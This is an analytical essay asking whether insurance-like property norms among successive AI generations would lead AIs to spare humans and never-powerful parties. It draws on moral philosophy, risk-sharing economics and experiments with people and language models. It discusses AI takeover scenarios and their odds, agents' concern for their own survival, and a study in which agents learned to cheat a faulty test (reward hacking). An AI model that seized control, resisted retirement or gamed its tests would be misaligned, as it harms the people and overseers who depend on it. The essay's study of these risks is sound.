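### How quickly the generations arrive

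If a single AI outgrew everyone else almost at once, there would be no chain of successive AIs. Yudkowsky and Soares consider this plausible, and add that several AIs might instead merge or build one successor to represent them all. Assadi agrees that property rights would offer little protection if a single AI pulled ahead this way, but thinks that scenario is unlikely.

The essay puts the chance of a "software intelligence explosion", in which AIs rapidly improve AI software without needing many new chips, at 5–10%. This depends largely on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. Improvements accelerate if r is above 1 and taper off if it is below 1. Assadi thinks the chance that r has been above 1 recently is about 50%. The estimate for an explosion is lower because past progress also relied on more chips and new data, which would both be scarce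 if progress were very fast.

Assadi also expects AIs to work alongside people for a long time, because their skills are uneven. In the essay, last edited in January 2026, Assadi notes that models which excelled at competitive programming still struggled to book flights, but examples like that date quickly. The argument works only if AIs depend on human institutions for long enough to acquire property under human law, and they have less time to do so as the gaps in their skills close.

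A chance to take over the world could also change an AI's incentives, because a successful takeover might prevent any successor from arriving. A commenter called harfe imagines an AI that could make 10²² paper clips after a takeover but buy only 10¹⁸ with wages. It would prefer the takeover even with a 10% chance of success. Barnett sees no reason to think that force would bring such large benefits, since the United States seems to gain more from trading with small countries than it would from invading them.

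Barnett would also choose a 99% chance of controlling 1% of the universe over a 10% chance of controlling 90%. A risk-neutral AI would choose the second gamble, which is worth about nine times as much on average. Because property rights act as a form of insurance, they are more likely to restrain AIs that dislike risk.

Assadi estimates a 5–10% risk of an outcome such as human extinction or enslavement even if AIs hold property, and perhaps twice that if they do not. Most of the risk that remains when AIs hold property comes from one AI, or a tightly coordinated group, that very rapidly outgrows the rest of the economy.

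Slow progress has a drawback, because it makes successors less imminent. When generations follow each other quickly, q is high and the wait is short, so δ is close to 1. But each generation then has less time to accumulate property, which keeps L small. Language models now overtake each other so often that a leading model can be almost certain to become obsolete, but has little time to accumulate property first.

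### What today's models have to lose

Today's models have a high q, but they own nothing, so in terms of property their L is zero. Assadi tells AXRP that giving property to Claude Opus 4.5 would make little sense, and that the proposal is meant for AIs whose desires persist across contexts. An agent that manages a user's savings has something to protect, but the savings belong to the user, who can switch to a newer agent.

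A model might still care about its own survival, as many agents in Masumori and Ikegami's simulation seemed to. But as Salib points out, developers are likely to stop spending resources on running obsolete models. A retired model stops running because of its developer's decision, not because a newer model robs it, and a norm among AIs would do little to change that decision.

A developer's promise to keep a retired model's weights would address the threat more directly. It would protect a model that cared only about not being erased, but not one that wanted to keep working. Like the outside floor in the two-agent example, the promise might also weaken the insurance motive, because a model that could rely on its developer would have less need for other AIs' protection.

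Training could weaken the motive further. Assadi hopes that companies will train AIs to willingly hand over their wages to repay the cost of creating them, and thinks Anthropic could easily train a version of Claude to do this. An AI that gives away everything it earns has no savings for a successor to take. But Assadi expects AIs' values to drift until some want to keep their wages. People would then rely mainly on property rights for protection. Those AIs would have something to insure, but they would also have more reason to want what people own.

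## Does the norm cover those who were never powerful?

An AI that expects to become obsolete has a reason to protect obsolete agents, but that reason does not extend to parties that never had power. Philosophers have argued about such parties since at least 1751, when David Hume published *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals*. Hume imagined a rational species living among people but so weak in body and mind that it could never "make us feel the effects of their resentment". He thought that humanity would require people to treat these creatures gently, but that people would not owe them justice and the creatures could have no property that their masters had to respect.

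Sugden (2019), in *Hume's theory of justice and Vanderschraaf's Vulnerability Objection*, explains the distinction using Hume's earlier *Treatise*, where humanity and justice are both real and equally strict moral obligations but have different origins. A father looks after his children because he is naturally inclined to, and people blame a father who doesn't. Justice begins with self-interest. People first respect one another's property because each of them gains from the practice, and only later come to see theft as wrong. Creatures that can neither help nor harm anyone have nothing to contribute to such a practice. *Hume on Resentment* adds that Hume would not even call dealings with them "society", because society presupposes some degree of equality.

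Hume also noticed how convenient this reasoning could be. European settlers in the Americas were "tempted to imagine" that they stood in the same relation to the native peoples, and often treated them without justice or humanity. The strong usually decide who counts as powerless, and they benefit from defining that category too broadly.

### The objection to mutual advantage

Later philosophers developed Hume's idea into theories of justice as mutual advantage, in which the rules of justice are those that self-interested people would accept because each of them gains. The insurance argument has the same structure. The standard objection to these theories is that they leave out anyone who cannot contribute. David Gauthier, who defended one of the best-known versions in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), accepted this, writing that animals, the unborn and people born with severe disabilities fall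 "beyond the pale" of a morality based on mutual benefit. Martha Nussbaum and Allen Buchanan (not the economist James Buchanan) see this exclusion as a reason to reject such theories.

Almost everyone contributes something, but Eriksson (2022) points out in *Sharing with the vulnerable?* that a selfish group will ask whether a member adds more than they take out, or could do enough damage to be worth appeasing. A party that was never powerful meets neither condition.

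Insurance cannot fill this gap, because it only gives people a reason to protect those whose position they might one day share. People are helpless when they are asleep, yet hardly any society suspends their rights at night. Van Schoelandt (2022), in *Three vulnerability objections to justice as mutual advantage*, argues that mutual advantage easily explains this, because everyone sleeps and wakes up able to cooperate again. Most people also fall ill at some point, and most children grow up to contribute. A healthy adult might even pay into a scheme for people who become disabled later in life, because they could become disabled too. But a healthy adult cannot become someone who was disabled from birth. Likewise, the fastest agent in the shared pool will never become the small agent that has only ever run one maintenance script.

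One response is that fewer parties are powerless than we tend to think. A person who cannot walk is less disadvantaged where buildings have ramps, and Stephen Hawking contributed a great deal to physics despite a severe physical disability. A small AI model might likewise be useless in a pool designed for large ones, but valuable if someone divided the work differently. Eriksson accepts this but notes that selfish people will redesign things only when they gain more from the extra contributions than they lose by redesigning, so some people would still be left out.

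Other philosophers have suggested that severely disabled people contribute by being trusting or loving, or just by obeying the law. Eriksson finds these suggestions unconvincing. If love were the contribution, a person's food would depend on making someone else feel loved, and a provider could mistreat them without losing anything. Nobody has a selfish reason to reward the good behaviour of someone who could do no damage anyway.

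### Vanderschraaf's reply

Vanderschraaf (2011), in *Justice as mutual advantage and the vulnerable*, argues that the objection depends on an extra assumption, which he calls the Contribution Requirement. It states that only people who contribute are owed a share. A theory of mutual advantage can do without it and require contributions only from those who are able to make them. Vanderschraaf supports this with an example. The version in his later book *Strategic Justice*, which Eriksson describes, is a repeated game with these rules:

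1. The game has no fixed end, and the members meet in new pairs each round.
2. Chance decides whether a member is active or inactive in a round, and whether an active member is a provider or a recipient.
3. A provider produces a good and decides how much of it to offer. An active recipient can refuse the offer, which destroys the good for both. An inactive recipient can do nothing.
4. A provider who offers an innocent partner less than half becomes guilty.
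5. Providers offer half to innocent partners and nothing to guilty ones. Active recipients accept any offer from an innocent provider and refuse every offer from a guilty one.

A provider paired with an inactive recipient could keep the whole good, and the recipient could not retaliate. But the provider would then be guilty, so later providers would give it nothing and active recipients would destroy whatever it produced. Inactive members have no duties under the rules, so the rules protect a member who is always inactive as well as one who is inactive only occasionally. The rules do require members to know one another's records so that they can tell who is guilty.

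Members who are sometimes active have a reason to want these rules, because they will be inactive at other times. Vanderschraaf considers an unlucky provider whose partners are always inactive, so it gives half of everything to partners who could not have refused a smaller share. If that provider is itself inactive more than about 29% of the time, it still does better when everyone shares with inactive recipients than when providers share only with active ones.

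Eriksson replies that this comparison omits a third rule, which is to share with everyone except those who are permanently inactive. Members who are sometimes active would like that rule best, because they would keep all their own insurance and divide the same goods among fewer people. In Vanderschraaf's model, they have a reason to punish neglect of someone who is temporarily helpless, but the model does not explain why they would choose to punish neglect of someone who is permanently helpless.

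The difference between the two rules can be small. Sugden describes a simpler scheme, based on the collections that some British workers took up for sick workmates before the welfare state. In each period one worker, chosen at random, is sick and the others contribute. Anyone who fails to contribute loses the right to receive help until they pay again. The scheme can cover workers who can never pay by always treating them as in good standing.

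Suppose there are ten workers, and each contribution costs the giver 1 unit and is worth 3 to the recipient. If one worker can never pay, the other nine each gain an average of 1.5 units per period from a scheme that includes that worker and 1.6 from one that doesn't. If five can never pay, the other five each gain 0.3 from an inclusive scheme and 0.8 from one that covers only themselves. If six can never pay, the other four gain nothing from the inclusive scheme.

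If nobody could tell which workers would never be able to pay, the group would have to help every sick worker or none. It would help everyone as long as no more than five of the ten could never pay. This uncertainty could therefore protect the powerless, but Eriksson notes that permanent, severe disabilities are usually easy to recognise. A software agent's history may be even easier to check, since an agent in a shared pool leaves records of what it has done.

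Sugden does not think the inclusive scheme is mutually advantageous. Two farmers might agree to help with each other's harvests, but neither would make that agreement with someone who could never help. People might include those who cannot pay because leaving them out would be inhumane, or because it is a small step from "everyone who is not sick should contribute" to "everyone who is not sick should contribute if they can". Once the inclusive rule exists, self-interest is enough to keep people following it. Sugden sees no reason to worry about whether this counts as justice. But how the rule is first adopted matters a great deal to the insurance argument, because a purely selfish agent would have no reason to include those who cannot pay.

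### Adding a third party to the pool

The earlier two-agent model can show how much protection a threat like Vanderschraaf's could support. In each period, a coin toss gives one agent 9 units and the other 1. Utility is the square root of income, and δ is 0.95. Now add a third party that has no income and can do nothing to either agent.

Suppose the rule is that the third party receives x units per period and the two agents split the rest equally. If the strong agent fails to pay, its partner never shares with it again. An agent that keeps the rule has (10 − x)/2 units in every period, which is worth 20 × √((10 − x)/2) in total. A strong agent that breaks the rule keeps 9 units today, worth 3 in utility. After that it lives on its own income, which is worth 2 per period on average, or 38 over all later periods. Breaking the rule is therefore worth 41, and the agent keeps it if

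20 × √((10 − x)/2) ≥ 41.

This is true as long as x is no more than about 1.6. At that limit, the two agents have 4.2 units each.

The payment comes out of what the two agents gain by insuring each other. An agent on its own values an even chance of getting 9 units or 1 as much as a certain 4. Sharing gives the pair a certain 10 units instead of the equivalent of 8, so the third party can get at most 2, however patient the agents are. The threat would not make risk-neutral agents pay anything, since they have no use for insurance. The limit also falls when power lasts longer. If an agent stays strong for ten periods on average, and the two still split the rest equally, the threat can make them pay at most about 0.25 units.

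Paying the third party nothing is also an equilibrium. If each agent expects the other to overlook neglect, neither has a reason to pay, and both keep 5 units per period instead of 4.2, which they prefer. The threat of exclusion can also enforce norms that don't help the weak. It could just as well force the two agents to destroy 1.6 units every period, since their own payoffs would be the same as if they gave those units to the third party.

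Van Schoelandt separates three versions of the objection to mutual advantage: that it cannot protect the vulnerable, that it does not guarantee their protection, and that it probably will not protect them. Examples like this one answer only the first. Van Schoelandt concedes the second, but suggests that a guarantee may be too much to demand of a theory of justice. That may be a good answer for someone defining justice, but predicting how AI agents will behave requires an answer to the third version, and the agents' own preferences favour neglecting the vulnerable.

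The threat is also weak because the agents can renegotiate. If the strong agent neglects the third party, its partner is supposed to end all sharing, but the partner would then have only its own risky income. Both would gain by ignoring the breach and splitting the 10 units between themselves. Ligon and colleagues describe a punishment in which sharing continues on terms that favour the partner. This would give the partner a selfish reason to punish neglect, but the two agents could still agree beforehand to stop paying the third party and to stop punishing each other for it.

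Such an agreement is easy for two agents that can talk. It may be much harder for thousands, because the first agent to stop contributing could lose its standing before the others had agreed to change the rule. A large population might therefore keep following a protective rule for some time after its members had stopped wanting it. That would help a party that was never powerful only if something other than insurance had established the rule.

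### When contributors leave together

The two agents form a smaller insurance group when they drop the third party. Genicot and Ray (2003), in *Group Formation in Risk-Sharing Arrangements*, study when groups break up this way. They model a community of identical people whose incomes are high or low at random. Unlike earlier models, theirs lets several people with high incomes leave together and insure one another. They count this as a threat only if the breakaway group could itself withstand further breakaways.

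If people can leave only one at a time, larger groups are easier to sustain. If they can leave together, group size is limited, even in an enormous community. Each new member evens out the group's luck a little less than the one before. Once a stable group is big enough to provide most of the benefits of insurance, a bigger one adds little, and its lucky members would rather leave together than contribute.

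In one example, ten people each have a 40% chance of receiving 3 units in a period and otherwise receive 2. Their risk aversion (γ) is 1.6 and δ is 0.83. If people could leave only individually, all ten could stay together and would get 85% of the benefit of full insurance. If groups can also leave, only pairs and groups of three are stable. The best arrangement is then three groups of three and one person alone, which provides 34% of the benefit on average.

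A greater need for insurance can shrink the group that shares risk. In a community of three, Genicot and Ray find a level of risk at which all three can insure one another, and a higher level at which they cannot, because two of them could do well enough by leaving to insure each other. At a still higher level, all three can insure one another again. AI agents that grew more worried about the future might therefore form smaller groups.

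Some evidence suggests that real groups behave like this. *Risk Sharing in Village Economies Revisited* (Bold and Broer, 2021) compared the model with data from rural Indian villages. The model predicted a realistic amount of insurance, and the largest groups that could withstand breakaways were much smaller than a typical village.

Everyone in these models has something to offer, because anyone may have a high income next time. A party that is never powerful does not reduce anyone's risk, so a group of any size would be better off without it. Genicot and Ray assume that people with low incomes will not join a breakaway, because they are about to receive help and the larger group will insure them better in future. Neither reason would stop the weak agent in the three-party pool from joining the strong agent in dropping the third party. The weak agent would get 5 units today instead of 4.2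 and would be better insured afterwards.

### Why people do not spare pigs

People already live alongside creatures much like the ones Hume imagined, though less rational. In the AXRP interview, Filan uses pigs to test Assadi's claim that AIs would respect people's property for fear of losing their own next. By the same logic, people should spare pigs in the hope that more capable AIs will one day spare people. Assadi agrees that people have not done this, and gives several reasons why AIs might treat people differently.

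One difference is that animals cannot understand an offer. If ants could follow instructions and understood wages, people might hire them to clean the insides of pipes, an example Assadi credits to the researcher Katja Grace. People might even give mosquitoes fake blood in return for not being bitten. Humans already understand trade, so AIs could trade with them. This is a good reason to expect some trade with people who can still do something useful. But it does not give the strong a reason to protect a party that understands the offer but has nothing to sell.

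Filan says animals seem to understand not wanting to be killed, and a right not to be killed is about as basic as rights get. Assadi answers that animals don't respect that right in others, since pigs and cattle sometimes kill people and chickens would too if they were the size of dinosaurs. Assadi would be equally pessimistic about people who killed AIs. Filan replies that this is the wrong kind of reciprocity for Assadi's argument, which depends on the strong fearing someone stronger, whether or not the weak behave well. Filan seems right. If AIs protect people only because people leave them alone, they are responding to a threat or returning a favour, and neither reason applies to a party that can do nothing to them.

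Assadi also argues that people have an unusually strong reason to kill pigs, because they want to eat pigs in particular and almost nothing else in the universe is such good food for them. An AI looking for raw materials would gain very little from human bodies, because most of the matter that people control is in other things. This might weaken its reason to kill people, but not its reason to take their land and buildings, and as Filan notes, people need some things outside their bodies to survive.

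Assadi's most convincing reply is that AIs will expect successors, whereas most people have never considered that something more capable than they are might arrive and judge how they treated the weak. For nearly all of history people, like the colonists in Tasmania, have seen almost no chance of being overtaken, so they had no reason to spare anyone as insurance.

The people who do expect to be overtaken provide a rough test. Filan's impression is that people who work on AI risk are more likely than others to be vegetarian, but that most are not. Assadi says the argument might be a reason to go back to being vegetarian. However, one person's diet will hardly change how AIs treat people, so even someone fully convinced would gain almost nothing by giving up pork. A country deciding whether to end pig farming would be a better test, because AIs might at least notice the decision. No such case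 came up in the interview.

People did not protect dodos, but where they do protect animals, affection explains it better than fear. Assadi thinks dog-eating is rare in Western countries because people love dogs, and that early AIs may feel much the same about people, as Claude already seems to. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares similarly say that the limited laws protecting pets and ecosystems reflect human values and tastes.

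Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine a city whose laws give most of the property to mice. The mice make the big decisions by running across a board marked with the options, and the human residents must obey. Yudkowsky and Soares predict that the humans would end up with nearly all the power, although nobody could say exactly when or how. Laws can protect the powerless for as long as the strong want to keep them, but the mice could not make the humans want to.

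### Who goes behind the veil?

Behind an imagined veil of ignorance, the chooser could turn out to be anyone, but somebody first has to decide who "anyone" includes. Rawls assumed that all citizens would be fully cooperating members of society over a complete life. As Sugden notes, he set aside people with permanent disabilities so severe that they could not cooperate in the usual sense. Rawls also said that no account of justice should be expected to cover every case of right and wrong.

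Other philosophers have drawn the boundary differently. Cynthia Stark would leave severely disabled people out of the original position but include them at a later stage, when the parties choose a constitution. Mark Rowlands has extended the veil to animals. A still wider version includes every being that can feel pleasure or suffering, and perhaps some future AI systems. Vanderschraaf reaches a similarly wide group by starting from mutual advantage. He argues that without the Contribution Requirement, a society might also have to protect embryos and certain nonhuman creatures. He concludes that the theory's real problem may be that it includes too many parties.

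The three-party pool shows how much depends on this decision. Suppose that a chooser behind the veil divides the 10 units permanently, giving x to the third party and half of the rest to each of the two agents. If p is the chance of being the third party, the chooser wants the x that maximises

(1 − p) × √((10 − x)/2) + p × √x.

| Chance of being the third party, p | Units the chooser gives it |
|---|---|
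| 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.24 |
| 20% | 1.1 |
| One in three | 3.3 |

The chooser's tastes and reasoning are the same in every row. If only contributors are behind the veil, p is zero and the third party gets nothing. If all three parties are behind it with equal chances, each gets a third. The third party's share is then about twice the 1.6 units that the two agents could be held to giving in the repeated game, so a rule that looked ideal from behind the veil would still need an outside enforcer.

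A selfish agent has no reason to accept a p above its actual chance of becoming the third party. Harsanyi's argument for equal chances fails here because it assumes that agents don't know who they will be, and a strong agent knows it will never be a pig or a maintenance script. His moral argument, that everyone's interests deserve the same weight, would persuade only an agent that already believed this.

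Nussbaum argues that who designs the rules and whom the rules are for are separate questions, though in social contract theories the answer to both tends to be the same. The designers could decide to count the interests of pigs, which cannot help design rules, but insuring themselves against becoming weak would not lead them to do so.

Even an agent that wanted to include everyone would have to decide how to count them. Suppose the pool contains two powerful agents and 98 maintenance scripts. A chooser who is equally likely to end up in any position has a 98% chance of being a script, and the fairest division gives all 100 parties 0.1 units each. But the 98 scripts might be copies of one program. Yudkowsky and Soares note that it is unclear whether a copied AI counts as one AI or many. If every copy counted separately, an agent could increase its share by copying itself.

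In one situation, a strong agent's uncertainty about its own future might lead it to support protection for parties that were never powerful. Suppose a company could move the agent to minor work and erase the record of its past work. Other agents would then be unable to tell it apart from a script that had only ever done minor work. If the agent thought there was a 10% chance of this, it would want about 0.24 units set aside for whoever was in that position, without proof that they had once been powerful. A script that had never had power would receive the same protection for as long as nobody could tell the two apart.

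## Do norms learned in one setting carry over to others?

When nobody can tell a script that never had power from a demoted agent, agents that protect the weak as insurance for themselves will protect both. When the difference is easy to see, the script needs some other protection, and habit might provide it. An agent that has spent years sharing with others that might return the help could go on sharing with those that never will, much as people leave tips in towns they don't expect to visit again.

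A norm learned in one setting might carry over to other tasks or to other beneficiaries, and each needs separate evidence. Suppose the fastest agent in the shared pool learns to share computing time with three other agents, then starts sharing storage space with them too. The norm has carried over to a new task, but that tells us little about whether the agent will share computing time with the maintenance script, which can give nothing in return.

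### Habits that people bring to a new game

*Habits of Virtue* (Peysakhovich and Rand, 2016) provides the clearest human evidence. In the study, 96 people at a Harvard laboratory played a series of prisoner's dilemmas. In each round, two players earned 4 units each if both cooperated and 1 each if both defected. If only one defected, that player earned 5 or 6 and the other earned nothing. In some sessions, each game had a 7 in 8 chance of continuing after every round, so players did better by cooperating. In the other sessions the chance was 1 in 8, and players learned to defect.

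Everyone then played several single-round games, including a dictator game with 100 units to divide. Players from the long games gave away 22.7% on average, compared with 9.5% for those from the short games. Wealth does not explain the difference, since the researchers had given the short-game players more money at the start and the long-game players finished the first stage with slightly less.

The recipients in that dictator game had also played the first stage, so people might have been rewarding or punishing the kind of partner they had just met. Peysakhovich and Rand therefore repeated the test online with 237 Americans. This time the recipient was a stranger who had not played the earlier games and made no decisions, which the researchers made very clear to the givers. People gave 27.4% after long games and 16.5% after short ones, so a habit formed among equals carried over to someone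 with no power over the giver.

The habit also affected whether people punished selfishness. In a second experiment with 122 participants, bystanders could pay to reduce the earnings of a dictator who had kept too much, and those who had played long games were more willing to do so. This matters for the powerless, who cannot punish anyone themselves and need others to do it.

These results are limited evidence about those who never hold power. The recipient was another person, so the giver could easily imagine being in their place, and the giving came straight after the games. It is also unclear whether the long games made people more generous or the short ones made them less so. People in dictator games typically give 28% on average, which is close to what they gave online after long games and well above what they gave in the laboratory after either long or short games. Much of the difference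 may therefore come from people learning to be selfish.

Carry-over was also weaker among people who stopped to think. At the end, participants answered three puzzles with tempting wrong answers, such as how long 50 printers take to print 50 pages if 10 printers take 10 seconds to print 10. (The answer is 10 seconds.) The type of game clearly affected the later choices of the 65 people who got at least one puzzle wrong, but had no significant effect on the 31 who got them all right. Peysakhovich and Rand conclude that people make a habit of whatever usually benefits them, and that careful thought can override the habit in situations where it doesn't. If they are right, carry-over is a poor safeguard against an agent that thinks carefully about every decision.

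### A rule in one game and behaviour in another

People can also carry a norm into a task they are doing at the same time. Engl, Riedl and Weber (2017), in *Spillover Effects of Institutions on Cooperative Behavior, Preferences, and Beliefs*, had 272 students in Maastricht and Zurich play two identical games side by side for 20 periods. In each game, each of four players had 20 points and decided how many to put into a common pot, which the researchers doubled and divided equally. For some groups, one of the two games had a rule that anyone who put in less than a set minimum lost all their income from that game for the period.

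When the researchers set a minimum contribution of 20 in one game, contributions to that game were 11.1 points higher than in groups without a rule. Contributions to the other game, which had no minimum, were 3.4 points higher, or 30% of the direct effect. When the groups voted on the minimum themselves, the increases were 8.1 and 3.1 points, so the second was 38% of the first.

Most of the extra giving came from students who would have given something anyway. The share of contributions above zero was 76% without a rule and 78% when the other game had a minimum of 20, but the average size of those contributions rose from 11.5 to 15.6 points. The rule seems to have made people who were already willing to cooperate give more, without getting those who gave nothing to start. This is discouraging for the insurance argument, which is meant to work for agents that start out selfish.

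After the 20 periods, the students played again without any rule, first with their old group and then with strangers. Students whose groups had voted on their rule gave significantly more to the strangers than students whose groups had never had one. For groups with an imposed rule, the increase was too small to rule out chance. Students from both kinds of group expected strangers to contribute more and were more willing to match what strangers gave.

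However, the strangers were contributors too. Someone who gives because they expect others to give has no such reason to help a party that cannot contribute. Engl and colleagues therefore provide good evidence that norms carry over to new tasks and some evidence that they carry over to new partners, but the dictator game with a passive stranger is closer to the maintenance script's position.

Even an effective rule may have little influence elsewhere. In a follow-up, groups chose a minimum contribution of 0 or 20 points by majority vote. Nearly all chose 20, and contributions under the rule averaged 19.1 points. But contributions to the other game rose by only 0.7 points, which was not statistically significant. In another follow-up, the researchers imposed a minimum that started low and rose over time, and the effect on the other game grew as the minimum rose. People may learn more from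 a norm they see getting stronger than from one that starts at full strength.

### Does cooperation in AI agents travel between tasks?

An AI agent may cooperate in a famous game because it recognises the game, or even just the names of the actions. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, 2026) tested four open models on the prisoner's dilemma. The three larger ones cooperated in every round when they had to answer without reasoning first. When the two actions were renamed "Circle" and "Square", cooperation fell to between 36% and 52%. In six new dilemmas with random payoffs and the same neutral names, the three models cooperated between 0% and 39% of the time.

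The researchers also found a direction in the internal activity of the smallest model, Llama-3-8B, that controlled its choice in the prisoner's dilemma. A direction is roughly a pattern of activity that they could turn up or down. Turning it from the lowest setting to the highest raised the model's probability of cooperating from 0% to 92.5%.

The same direction did not produce cooperation in other games. In the Stag Hunt, where two hunters can catch a stag together or each catch a hare alone, strengthening the direction pushed the model towards the hare. It had little effect in Battle of the Sexes, where two players want to meet but prefer different events, and did not control the model's choices in Matching Pennies, where one player's gain is the other's loss. The direction therefore does not represent a general tendency to cooperate. If a rule about the weak were similarly tied to its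 setting, it might apply when a user described someone as "vulnerable" but fail when the same facts appeared in a scheduling table.

Newer models seem to depend less on how a game is worded. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, gave 25 models 38 games with neutral labels such as "Option J" and "Option F". Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 71.5% of the time in the prisoner's dilemma, while GPT-5 Nano did so 1.5% of the time. But even a strong tendency to cooperate did not extend to every kind of game, since models that often cooperated did not ask for less when bargaining over money.

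Small changes to a familiar game can also affect how models behave. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) reports that changing the scale of the payoffs altered how often models cooperated, even though the game stayed formally the same. The size of the effect depended on the model and the language.

A norm may also fail to pass from one model to the next. Affonso found that cooperation among OpenAI's small models fell from 50.3% in GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% in GPT-5 Nano, while in Google's Flash models it rose from 8.3% to 56.8% over four generations. An obsolete model that relied on its successors to keep a protective norm might or might not be protected, depending on how their developer trained them.

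Sharing in a real pool would also take social skill, since an agent has to work out the local norm and persuade others to keep it. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest that tested such skills. Twenty-five teams built agents for situations such as haggling in a market, organising a strike and negotiating an alliance between two villages. The teams could practise on public scenarios, but the organisers scored the agents on 14 new ones with unfamiliar partners.

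The average score was 0.426 on a scale from 0 to 1. Scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower in scenarios that called for persuasion, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour, which are the skills agents need to maintain a norm. Several participants said their agents had done much better on the practice scenarios. All the agents ran on Gemma 2 9B, a small model with modest abilities even in 2024, when the contest took place, so current agents would probably do better. But most of the scenarios rewarded agents for finding deals that benefited both sides, so an agent could win without ever meeting a party that had nothing to offer.

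Developers can train cooperation directly, but tests of whether it carries over to other settings have been fairly narrow. Tennant and colleagues (2024), whose experiment is discussed in *MoralReason* (2025), rewarded a language model for following moral principles in simple games. The model applied these principles to other games, but those were too similar to the training games to show that it had learned something general. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025), Lu, Chen and Hansen trained versions of GPT-4o on a single game, a prisoner's dilemma in which one player moves first. One version learned from the choices of a purely selfish player and another from those of a morally motivated one. The partner in that game always has a move, so a model could learn to be fair to partners without learning how to treat parties that cannot make one.

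### Bad norms spread by the same route

People who played short games learned to keep more for themselves, and AI agents can learn bad habits in a similar way. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one test was faulty, so correct code failed it. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test. Agents could see a shared record of their teammates' work, and most cheated after seeing a cheat marked as accepted there.

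Vaid then gave agents a second problem with an empty record, so they had no new example to copy. The habit still carried over, as 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem cheated on the second, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty.

The habit of cheating carried over much less from one agent to another. When a fresh agent took over the second problem with only the first agent's written notes, 39% cheated, close to the 32% in the comparison group. In a separate experiment, cheating spread through networks of 256 agents on one problem, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the next. This may be partly because nothing in those networks was labeled "accepted". The habit seems to have depended largely on what was in an agent's current conversation. A protective norm that agents learned from one another might disappear just as easily when a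 new agent took over.

Models also differed. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats from teammates' code far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so a model that resists a bad norm in one setting may not resist it in another.

The spread of bad norms could give selfish AIs a reason to treat people well. In the chain of AI generations, c was the chance that taking people's property would lead to an AI losing its own property once it was overtaken. This could happen if taking from the weak became a habit. Suppose, purely for illustration, that c equalled the increase in cheating that Vaid measured. Within one conversation the increase was 38 percentage points, so with the earlier numbers, a generation would spare people if its chance of being overtaken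 was at least 29%. When a fresh agent took over, the increase was only 7 points, and no chance of being overtaken would be high enough to make a generation spare people.

Successors are fresh agents, so the lower figure may apply better to them. But developers might train successors on records of what earlier agents did, and habits learned in training can carry over more widely than habits picked up in a conversation. Vaid cites several studies in which models learned to cheat on some training tasks and then cheated on unrelated ones. Affonso cites work showing that fine-tuning a model on a narrow task can make it misaligned in unrelated areas. An agent trained to ignore maintenance scripts might therefore become less considerate towards people or obsolete agents.

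### Giving to a recipient that can do nothing

Experiments that test both cooperation and giving can show whether a model's fairness depends on the other side having some power. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) had eight models play the dictator game and the prisoner's dilemma 100 times each. The table pairs ordinary models with versions of them, or related models, designed to reason before answering.

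| Model | Average share given to a passive recipient | Games in which it cooperated with a partner |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49.6% | 95 of 100 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 42.0% | 16 of 100 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 47.3% | 96 of 100 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning) | 29.7% | 3 of 100 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 48.8% | 3 of 100 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 27.6% | 0 of 100 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.0% | 100 of 100 |
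| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (extended thinking) | 32.1% | 96 of 100 |

Models that shared with a powerless recipient often did not cooperate with a partner to the same degree. DeepSeek-V3 gave nearly half to a recipient that could do nothing, but almost never cooperated with a partner. If a single fairness rule controlled both choices, they should have matched. Cooperation among equals is therefore a poor guide to how a model will treat the powerless, though here the model was more generous to the powerless recipient than its cooperation suggested.

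Reasoning reduced giving in all four pairs, much as carry-over was weaker among people who solved the puzzles. The model o1 still gave away 42% on average, although it kept everything in 16% of its games. A selfish dictator would always keep everything, so reasoning had not made these models fully selfish towards passive recipients.

These models are all from 2024 and early 2025, and they had no more at stake than the models that chose rules behind a veil. The recipient was described only as "another player", which a model may treat as a person. Giving to such a player does not show how a model would treat an animal, a weaker model or a member of a group it considers alien.

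Li and Shirado also did not teach the models a norm before the dictator game. To test whether a learned norm extends to new beneficiaries, researchers could train agents to share in a pool where strong and weak agents change places, then add a party that never becomes strong. They would need a control group without this training to distinguish a learned habit from existing generosity. They could then repeat the test with different recipients, such as a small model, a simulated animal or an agent working for a rival company.

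### Would an agent learn the narrow rule or the broad one?

In a pool where any weak agent may become strong, the rules "protect the weak" and "protect those who may become strong" lead to the same behaviour. An agent could learn either rule, and nobody could tell which it had learned until it met a party that could never become strong.

The last round of a repeated game offers a glimpse of this problem, because a partner in that round can no longer punish anyone. In Affonso's ten-round games, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 both began by cooperating most of the time, and Gemini was still cooperating in more than half of its games in round nine. In round ten Gemini's cooperation fell to 0%, while Claude's was 57%. Gemini had apparently learned to cooperate with partners that could still punish it. Claude may have learned something broader, although Affonso notes that it might simply not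 have reasoned backwards from the end of the game. (People usually cooperate 10–20% of the time in the last round.)

A simple model suggests when training on an agent's own rewards would favour the narrow rule. Suppose an agent repeatedly meets weak parties that need help, and helping one costs it 1 unit. Parties that may become strong later return help worth 3 units on average, while never-powerful ones return nothing. Let f be the share of weak parties that are never powerful. An agent that helps everyone gains, on average,

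2(1 − f) − f = 2 − 3f.

An agent following the narrow rule helps only parties that it thinks may become strong. If it misjudges each party with probability e, it gains

2(1 − f)(1 − e) − fe.

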